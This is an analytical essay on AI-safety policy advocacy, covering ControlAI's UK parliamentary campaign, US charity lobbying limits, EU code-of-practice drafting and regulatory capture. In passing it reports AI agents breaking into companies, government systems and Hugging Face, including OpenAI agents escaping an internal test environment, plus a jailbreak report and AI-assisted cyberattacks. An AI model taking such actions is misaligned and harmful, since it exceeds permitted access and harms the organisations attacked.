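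When ControlAI showed this text to several MPs and staff members, they all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed it, but ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should ask how many people the advice came from, and demand much more evidence before giving up a central message than before changing a minor detail. That is sensible, though campaigners could easily use the same rule to ignore good advice. The MPs and staff were predicting how their colleagues would react, and ControlAI could test that prediction with little effort by asking the colleagues.

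The statement also attributes the warning about extinction to other people, which helped because legislators can sign it without personally predicting anything about extinction. The success therefore shows that the word "extinction" doesn't scare legislators away, but it is weaker evidence of how many of them expect a catastrophe.

British parliamentarians are usually polite, and few will tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so their compliments are weaker evidence of support than their signatures. García Martínez therefore judges meetings by what people do afterwards, such as signing, making an introduction or offering to host an event.

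A briefer also has to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential. García Martínez compares this to getting planning permission for a building, where it would be foolish to lose the permit over a windowsill. For example, a campaigner who wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous training run might compromise on which department holds the power, but not on whether it is binding.

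García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, of which only about a dozen were follow-ups. Relationships can also develop informally. When an MP offered to fetch coffee at the start of a short meeting that was already late, García Martínez declined because of the queue, but a colleague accepted. The colleague later explained that visitors who rush through their talking points seem to want to sell something and leave.

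### From ten supporters to 125

The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, because each had to take a position that almost no other politician had taken. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. García Martínez reports that after that, supporters began to recruit their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and the message spread "faster and faster".

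The published totals support only part of this account. By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the 70 or so parliamentarians briefed had signed, or roughly 25. The total passed 100 in the second week of December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It stood at 125 on 5 May 2026. The campaign gained about 4 supporters a month in its first six months, 11 a month over the next seven, and 5 a month over the five after that. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125".

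Growth sped up in 2025 but slowed again in 2026. ControlAI may have run out of people who were easy to persuade. It was also working on legislation by then, which left less time for collecting signatures. Either way, another campaign shouldn't count on support accelerating once it has 50 signatures.

Briefings were much more productive than emails from the public. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced 5 to 10 signatures, according to an estimate by lgonza and a co-author. They also found that 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Emails may also have made some politicians more willing to meet, which this comparison would miss.

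The 48.5% figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more sympathetic than those who didn't reply. It also can't account for all the signatures. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings, and even if every one had been a first meeting with a non-supporter, that rate would give only about 80 signatures. Around 45 people must have signed another way, such as by email or before their meeting.

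### Was the campaign unusually effective?

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that its campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months with about three full-time advisers working on Parliament. lgonza and the co-author recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

They disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data about itself and had the chance to comment on the draft.

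Several of the eight campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, but neither figure is much evidence about persuading a national legislator. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, and the Conservative Environment Network counted members of parliamentary groups, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs organising their own colleagues.

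The other three asked MPs to back something specific. Zero Hour wants a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a climate law. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs. Dividing each campaign's MPs by its years of parliamentary staff time gives a very different ranking from the headline figures:

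| Campaign | MPs | Duration | Parliamentary staff | MPs per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 3 | About 12 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

This is a little unfair to ControlAI, whose advisers spent much of their time on peers and the devolved legislatures. If they spent 42% of their time on MPs, matching the share of García Martínez's briefings that went to MPs, the figure rises to about 27, in the same range as Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. But using 16 months favours ControlAI, because that period starts in December 2024, and García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would make it 20 months.

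ControlAI therefore looks about as efficient as other successful campaigns. That is still impressive, because the others started with a familiar issue, while ControlAI was asking politicians about something most of them had never considered. The People's Pledge, for example, had the support of 61% of the public before it launched, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days.

Signing ControlAI's statement probably carried little political risk for most politicians, although the evaluation rates the request as demanding. The statement named no bill and asked the government to keep a promise it had already made, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing their party. A later letter is more encouraging. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back an outright ban on building superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10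 says no*). There is no public count of how many of them had signed the first statement. If most had, a large share of ControlAI's supporters in Westminster were willing to go well beyond it.

Most of the signatories were backbenchers (MPs without a government post) or peers. In Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and usually has a majority, so backbenchers can embarrass ministers and publicise ideas but can rarely pass a law that ministers oppose. AI companies, by contrast, concentrate on meeting ministers. Some of ControlAI's supporters do have influence of their own, including a former AI minister and a former defence secretary, and 15 former ministers signed the September letter.

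The other campaigns also show that collecting signatures is a long way from passing a law. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and Parliament passed it two years later. The Conservative Environment Network's group of MPs grew to more than 130, then fell to 49 after the 2024 election. Politicians who sign after one 45-minute meeting may also lose interest after meeting someone else, which is a good reason to hold more follow-ups.

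### Debates, an amendment and a bill

In January 2026 peers discussed superintelligence in two debates, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. On 29 January, one speaker took up another peer's comparison with the Warnock committee, whose rule against experimenting on human embryos after 14 days helped to set a world standard well before scientists could keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, claims that the group's work led to both debates, which is plausible because few other groups were talking to peers about superintelligence at the time. But such a debate doesn't oblige the government to do anything. In the Commons, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already said in a written answer in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

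A more concrete proposal followed on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, put forward an amendment to add a "kill switch" to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened lives, critical infrastructure or national security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment could have contained the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored the amendment.

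ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, so it deserves much of the credit for the text, but it has a weaker claim to credit for what the government did next. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, says that ministers rejected a kill switch in September because blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. In October ministers proposed their own changes to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that one was meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

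Sobel's amendment may have prompted ministers to consider adding AI rules to this bill. But by October, AI agents had broken into companies and government systems in several countries, which would have given any government with a cybersecurity bill before Parliament reason to amend it.

Sobel's next step was a bill of his own, which ControlAI drafted with the help of the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would ban the development and operation of superintelligence in the UK, restrict the technologies that lead to it, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek an international ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

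Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, the same day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The government had already made clear that it would not back a ban, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Later that month Narayan told a fringe event at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made training such models illegal. Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese thought the copyright claim overstated the law, since a company that trains on unlicensed material mainly risks being sued.

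On 19 November the Commons held its first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who led it, cited the summer's AI break-ins and the warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). ControlAI had spent two years making MPs familiar with the subject, but by then MPs could also have learned about it from the news.

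### The prime minister's statement

The most important British statement so far was Andy Burnham's warning to MPs on 30 November 2026 that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". There is little evidence that ControlAI's briefings led to it.

Burnham attributed the warning to his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office, which doesn't mention ControlAI. In the letter he read from, the institute also warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Two days earlier, he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he had also just dealt with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with AI tools. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for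 global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

According to García Martínez, ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by February 2026, but Burnham did not take office until July. Some officials may have stayed on and remembered the briefing. The letter of 11 September, which ControlAI published, asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and later that month he promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20. However, a prime minister looking for an international role on AI would probably have thought of the G20 anyway.

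Burnham's proposals also differ from ControlAI's. He called for human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse, but not for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI may have made it politically safer for him to speak so bluntly, because dozens of parliamentarians from several parties had already done so. That would be a modest contribution, and only people inside the government could confirm it.

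### Experiments on legislators

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of a briefing from the effect of the news. Nobody seems to have run one on AI risk, but political scientists have run several on other subjects, mostly in American state legislatures.

For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. Shortly before the vote, they gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. The same method would therefore probably lose a campaigner votes in districts where the proposal is unpopular.

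Kalla and Porter tried something similar on a larger scale in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). In two field experiments, they invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought about various policies. Despite repeated invitations, only 11% opened it. Those who did were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards. Legislators may distrust such data or forget it quickly. The low uptake suggests that campaigners who send legislators a poll or report can't count on them to read it.

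Personal briefings have produced better results in some experiments. Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) describes an experiment in a state legislature in which randomly chosen legislators received a briefing on a bill. Briefed legislators were more likely to co-sponsor it. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) found that the effect spread to legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague. This supports García Martínez's impression that interest passes from one parliamentarian to another.

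But *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect. Briefings can evidently make a difference, but any given briefing may not.

Messages from constituents can also sway legislators. Bergan and Cole, in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points. ControlAI's 10,000 emails had a much smaller direct effect, but their senders wanted legislators to take a position on an unfamiliar subject, while the Michigan callers wanted a vote for a popular and uncontroversial bill.

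These findings may not carry over to AI policy in Westminster or Washington. State legislators have few staff and vote on many obscure bills, so a little information can easily change how they vote. British MPs usually vote as their party tells them to. On a prominent issue with well-funded opponents, a legislator will also hear the other side.

ControlAI planned to contact every parliamentarian eventually, so it could have measured its effect with little extra work by choosing at random whom to contact first. For example, it could have contacted 325 of the 650 MPs in the first year and the rest in the second. At the end of the first year, it could have searched the official record for MPs in each group who had mentioned superintelligence. If 5% of the second group had done so, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 11% in the first group. MPs talk to each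 other, so some of the effect would have spread to the second group, making the effect look smaller than it was. A campaign starting in a new country could still run the same experiment.

### How much lobbying a US charity can do

ControlAI has started to repeat its British campaign in the United States, where the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices in about nine months. An American charity that wants to do the same can't make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities if it wants to qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. The law doesn't define "substantial", so a cautious charity may lobby much less than the law allows.

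Most charities can replace this vague rule with a spending limit by filing a short form. This is the 501(h) test, named after another section of the code. It allows a charity to spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its work gets the following allowance:

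| Part of the budget | Share allowed | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Fourth $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

At most a quarter of the allowance, here $62,500 of the $250,000, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about specific legislation.

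Much of a briefing campaign doesn't count as lobbying. Direct lobbying means giving a legislator or their staff a view on specific legislation, including proposals not yet introduced. An adviser who explains to a senator how AI models deceive their users, without mentioning legislation, isn't lobbying. If the adviser then asks the senator to co-sponsor a ban on superintelligence, that part of the meeting counts, along with the time spent preparing for it. Comments to an agency on a draft regulation don't count, because regulations aren't legislation under this definition.

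Suppose the charity employs three advisers, each at a total cost of $150,000, and they spend half their time on specific bills. Its direct lobbying comes to $225,000, which is within the limit. If the charity also spends $60,000 on advertisements asking people to write to Congress about one of the bills, it stays below the grassroots limit but exceeds the overall limit by $35,000. It would owe a 25% tax on the excess, or $8,750. A charity that exceeds its limits by more than 50%, averaged over several years, can lose its tax exemption.

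A group that wants to lobby more than this can set up a separate organisation under section 501(c)(4), which has no such limit on lobbying but can't offer its donors a tax deduction. For a small charity, the 501(h) allowance is often enough. An allowance of $250,000 could pay for more than 1,600 hours of an adviser's time at $150 an hour, and the charity could give most of its introductory briefings without using any of it.

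## Working with regulators and standards bodies

Once a legislature has passed a law on AI, regulators need detailed information that a campaign for MPs' signatures doesn't provide, such as how soon a company can realistically report a break-in, or which test would show that a model helps people build weapons.

This work is also slower than briefing politicians. A politician may sign a statement after one 45-minute meeting, whereas an official may reject a suggestion this year and come back to it when the rule is due for revision. By then the official will know which advisers gave accurate answers and which exaggerated. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction between issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the options to the one they want, and honest brokers, who use it to show the full range of options. Regulators can learn from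 both, but they will probably stop trusting an advocate who poses as a broker.

### Answering a consultation

Answering a consultation is the easiest way to help. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment in writing and consider the comments before they issue the final rule. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information related to AI. They set aside 10,452 with attachments shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed copies of form letters, which earlier research had found to have little measurable influence on final rules. Calls from constituents can sway a legislator, but one good comment will probably influence an agency more than 5,000 copies of the same letter.

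In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Suppose a draft rule requires companies to report any incident in which an AI system "causes serious harm". An agent that breaks into another company's network but takes nothing might not count. A useful comment would point this out, suggest adding "or gains unauthorised access to an outside system", and list real break-ins that the original wording would have missed. It would also estimate how much extra work the change would mean for companies, because the official will have to justify it.

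Commenters can check whether they influenced a rule by comparing the proposed and final versions and reading the agency's explanation of the changes. A mention in that explanation is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues report that a study of 854 US rules by Love found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly so that they can defend the rule in court. Even if the agency makes the change a comment requested, it may have done so because someone else asked for the same thing. The best public evidence of influence is distinctive wording that appeared in only one submission and then in the rule.

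Some officials make it easier to check whether feedback had an effect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains how its final version used the more than 60 submissions received on a published draft. It doesn't say who suggested what, so contributors can see which arguments had an effect but have to work out for themselves which were theirs.

### Drafting a code: the European example

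Helping to draft a code of practice takes months and usually requires at least one person who can follow every version. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented case. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which it would otherwise have to show by other means. The code is an interim measure while the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write formal standards, which could take three years.

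Thirteen independent experts began drafting the EU AI Act's Code of Practice in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Only about 20% of participants came from industry, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Google complained to the European Commission that other groups heavily outweighed model developers.

The developers had much better access, however. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it isn't neutral, but its account of the meetings is specific. Model developers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while everyone else had crowded online meetings. Participants in those meetings submitted questions beforehand and voted on which the organisers should answer.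 They could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

There is a reasonable case for the developers' workshops. The AI Act lets developers help draw up codes, while other groups may only support the process. Developers are also the ones who have to comply. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. But this doesn't explain why, as the Observatory's sources say, the other participants never received the promised minutes.

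The text changed considerably between versions:

| Version | Published | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | Lists six systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Separates risks that companies must assess, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from optional ones |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Makes large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk; weakens several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts" |
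| Final version | July 2025 | Drops the two tiers and the protection for whistleblowers; keeps external evaluation of models |

The change on discrimination is the clearest sign of influence. Papers that the Observatory obtained show that Google and Microsoft asked for it in identical words, and the third draft included it. The drafters may have had their own reasons, but few campaigners have evidence this good that their own suggestions had an effect. The companies succeeded only partly, because the final version dropped the optional tier. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcome its removal but still want the code to list discrimination by name.

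People who mainly fear a catastrophe had less reason to object to the two tiers, because the mandatory one covered loss of human oversight. They gained a requirement that outside evaluators test new models that pose systemic risks, with free access to the most capable versions, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. But they lost the whistleblower protection, and companies don't have to give regulators a full report on a model until they release it. Torchio and Goodgeri want companies to send interim reports earlier. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 strengthens their case, because it began in an internal test environment. The code is due for review by 2027, so an adviser could usefully start drafting an amendment on interim reports now.

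Industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to the companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The US government also sent the Commission a letter calling the code excessively burdensome. Each side had an incentive to complain about almost any text, so complaints from both don't show that the code was balanced. Torchio and Goodgeri judge the code an acceptable compromise and think the Commission mostly managed the process well, though it became less open towards the end.

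Near the end of the drafting, the companies' strongest argument was that they might not sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that a few US companies had seen the latest text and the other participants had not. They thought the Commission was giving the companies too much power by treating their signatures as the measure of success. The Commission could have made the code the official way to comply even if no company signed, and any company selling in Europe would still have had to obey the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta, which had said in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, is not listed as a signatory.

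Civil society groups could not make the same threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared that the minimum requirements would be even weaker without them. One representative told the Observatory that staying also let the organisers use the groups' presence as a "rubber stamp". A group in this position can reduce the problem by publishing its proposals during the process, so that people don't mistake its attendance for agreement.

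Fewer outsiders work on formal standards than on the code, although the standards may eventually replace it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that only 9% of the members of the European committee on AI standards came from civil society. A charity that can spare an engineer for three years might therefore have more influence on the standards than as one of 1,000 participants in a code.

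### Giving technical advice

Advisers can also help regulators between formal consultations. An official might ask, for example, whether a draft definition covers a model that another company has modified. A good answer would fit on a page and include a few borderline cases and the adviser's level of confidence. The adviser should also disclose any policy it favours. Officials are unlikely to credit such advice publicly, so the signs that it worked are a follow-up question or a later draft that deals with the borderline cases.

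Regulators need advisers from outside AI companies as well as inside them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that developers' expertise is necessary but not enough, because harm often depends on how people use a system. Long conversations, for instance, can make a chatbot's safety training less effective in ways its developers didn't anticipate. A psychiatrist may understand the danger to a vulnerable user better than the engineers who trained the model, and someone who defends hospital networks may know more about what a hacking tool could do to them.

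### Sharing test results and incidents

A useful incident report identifies the exact version of the model, what people had asked it to do, which safeguards were on and what happened. It includes enough detail for a regulator to repeat the test and lists what the company still doesn't know. The report has had an effect if the regulator changes a threshold, or if the company fixes the problem or delays a release. If the regulator only acknowledges receiving it, the next report should probably end with a specific recommendation.

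Safety staff at frontier developers can help regulators and standards bodies better than anyone else, because they see test results first and can warn officials through the company's official channels. They also know which tests a developer could pass without making its model safer, and they can persuade their managers to report incidents quickly and keep the records investigators will need.

Contracts and trade secrecy restrict what AI developers' staff can tell regulators about unreleased models, and anything they send a regulator officially is the company's position. A safety researcher who thinks a proposed rule is too weak usually can't say so in the company's response to a consultation. An outsider can say so, but may not have the evidence. Sometimes the regulator can get that evidence without a leak. If an outsider persuades it to ask all developers for a particular test result, staff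 can supply the result in the company's official answer.

### Government access before release

The US government depends heavily on companies' cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order calls the arrangement voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the president couldn't lawfully have made it compulsory without support from a statute.

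Even so, companies may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models, so other developers know that officials can cause them serious trouble. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises that decision as arbitrary. Officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger. When officials have no settled way to weigh a test result, a single report can have a large effect, so testers should be especially careful not to overstate what they found.

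Personal contacts matter even more when the rules are secret, because outside experts can't suggest better wording for a document they haven't seen. In August the White House invited AI companies to review its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The White House finalised the text that month but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In October the White House and several leading companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation and approves of it in many ways, but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered.

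The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing institute, works through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The think tank prefers voluntary agreements to licensing because it fears that any administration would use a licensing power for political ends. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation, though the inspection power that ministers proposed in October could change that.

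A testing institute without formal powers has to make developers want to work with it. It needs secure computers, a record of keeping secrets and staff whose judgement developers respect. If developers cooperate, it can learn about a dangerous ability while there is still time to delay a release. But it has a reason not to annoy them, because they could stop sending it models.

### Taking a post in government

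A specialist can join a regulator permanently or on secondment, working there for a fixed period while keeping a job elsewhere. Torchio and Goodgeri urged the European AI Office to hire more technical experts, noting that the UK's institute had 250 employees. A good recruit can check a company's claims, explain test results to lawyers and write the first draft of guidance that outsiders see only months later.

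One employee's effect on a rule is hard to isolate because many people edit the text and most drafts stay private. A better test is whether the office can do something after the secondment that it couldn't do before, such as run its own evaluation of a new model. Insiders also give up some freedom to campaign. For example, the unpaid independent experts who drafted the European code had to promise not to disclose details of the process for five years without permission.

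It also matters who pays the people working with a regulator. Someone on loan from an AI company may hesitate to propose a rule that would make work harder for the colleagues they will return to. Someone whose salary comes from a charity that wants a ban on superintelligence also has a conflict of interest. The regulator should know about these ties and keep the person away from decisions that directly affect whoever pays them.

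### Capture

The main danger of working closely with companies is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to see things as the regulated companies do. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. For example, a regulator might conclude that the best safety test is the one developers already run, because it has never seen another one work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is particularly prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies for advice, even though the companies have a stake in the resulting policy.

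British ministers hear from industry far more than from anyone else. lgonza and a co-author, who are allies of ControlAI, used official disclosures to count at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings from October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314 took place at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI. Industry voices in AI meetings there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

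The true totals are probably higher, because the disclosures leave out special advisers' meetings and informal contacts. Civil servants meet companies too. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) reports that senior officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company. When a government discusses buying a company's products while deciding how to regulate it, officials have another reason to stay on good terms with it. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, complained in Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* that ministers seemed to listen only to "the ones with something to sell".

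None of this proves capture, as lgonza and the co-author acknowledge, because meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The disclosures also contain very little detail about what people discussed. DSIT (2026), the department's record for the last of the five quarters, describes each meeting in a single line, such as "To discuss AI infrastructure". Companies also disagree with each other. In October 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, met Universal Music Group about AI and copyright, on which record companies and AI developers often want opposite things. The ratio shows whose problems ministers hear about most, but finding out whether the meetings changed policy would require comparing what companies asked for with what ministers then did.

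The US consultations provide some evidence against one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. Tran and colleagues found that comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. But trade associations usually speak for businesses, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies themselves. The researchers excluded attached reports, so a long technical study attached by a company would not have affected the count. They also did not measure what regulators believed.

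Research on the results of consultations is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite several studies in which businesses and other well-funded commenters disproportionately influenced final US rules, while others found at best a weak link between what commenters asked for and what the rules contained. A rule that suits a company may also be a good rule. Companies can influence regulators less directly, by funding academic research or controlling the data and computing power that independent researchers need. A regulator that consulted only academics could then still hear mostly about questions that companies had chosen.

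### Keeping industry's knowledge without its conclusions

Shutting companies out would make the rules worse, because they know how long a test takes, which records they keep and what a model can do before anyone else has seen it. The Disruptive Competition Project, run by a technology trade association, argued during the European drafting that developers needed better representation, more time to comment and strong protection for trade secrets. More time would also have helped small charities, since many had only one or two people following the process. Protection for trade secrets is reasonable when a company explains how its security works, but it can also hide a weak safety test.

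A regulator's own technical staff are probably the most valuable safeguard, because they can test a company's claims themselves instead of having to either trust or ignore them. External evaluators serve a similar purpose, provided the developer doesn't choose them and can't stop them from publishing. Regulators can also give everyone the same drafts at the same time and publish minutes of private workshops, with trade secrets removed. These measures require few resources and would have addressed many of the complaints about the European code.

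Rules on conflicts of interest are harder to enforce. The Commission hired three consultancies to support the drafting, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultancies reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. One of them, Wavestone, had recently won a partner award from Microsoft, and another belonged to Accenture, which works with several developers. An expert on public administration told the Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. Euronews (2025) reported in June that two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

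The Ombudsman has since dealt with other complaints about AI policy. After a member of the European Parliament pointed to possible discrepancies between the AI Act and the code, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more clarity, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Another inquiry concerns the Commission's AI envoy, who owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner quoted in Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. Such complaints can embarrass the Commission, but they usually come after it has signed the contract or made the appointment, and the Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding. An outside group can often do more by asking about conflicts of interest before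 the drafting starts.

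## Keeping up with a field that changes monthly

An adviser with no conflict of interest can still mislead an official by repeating something that was true six months ago. This would rarely matter in most areas of policy, but AI can change a lot in that time. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August.

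### What out-of-date knowledge costs

Advice based on outdated facts can address the wrong systems. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot will propose rules about its answers. Those rules would have done little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the harm came from what the agents did.

Advisers also lose credibility when their facts are out of date. An official who has just met a company about its newest model will notice if all the adviser's examples involve the previous year's models, and may start to doubt the rest of the advice. García Martínez found that briefing politicians requires keeping up with developments across the field, because they ask unexpected questions and want immediate answers.

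Many officials know they lack information about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Fifty-two percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. These figures measure confidence, so an official who was sure of outdated facts would count as adequately informed. Congressional offices and British parliamentarians had similar gaps in 2024 and 2025.

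The share of local officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, one taken before ChatGPT came out and one after. Officials can evidently change their minds within a year, so an adviser's knowledge of their views also goes out of date. Even the second survey, which appeared in 2025, describes officials' views in mid-2023.

None of this proves that better-informed officials write safer rules. It does suggest that many of them would welcome the information.

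### When following the news isn't worth it

An hour of AI news every working day comes to about 230 hours a year, or nearly six working weeks. Someone who reads every model announcement mostly learns test scores that the next announcement will replace. A policy adviser could instead use that time to learn how a regulator's powers work, which will still be useful in five years.

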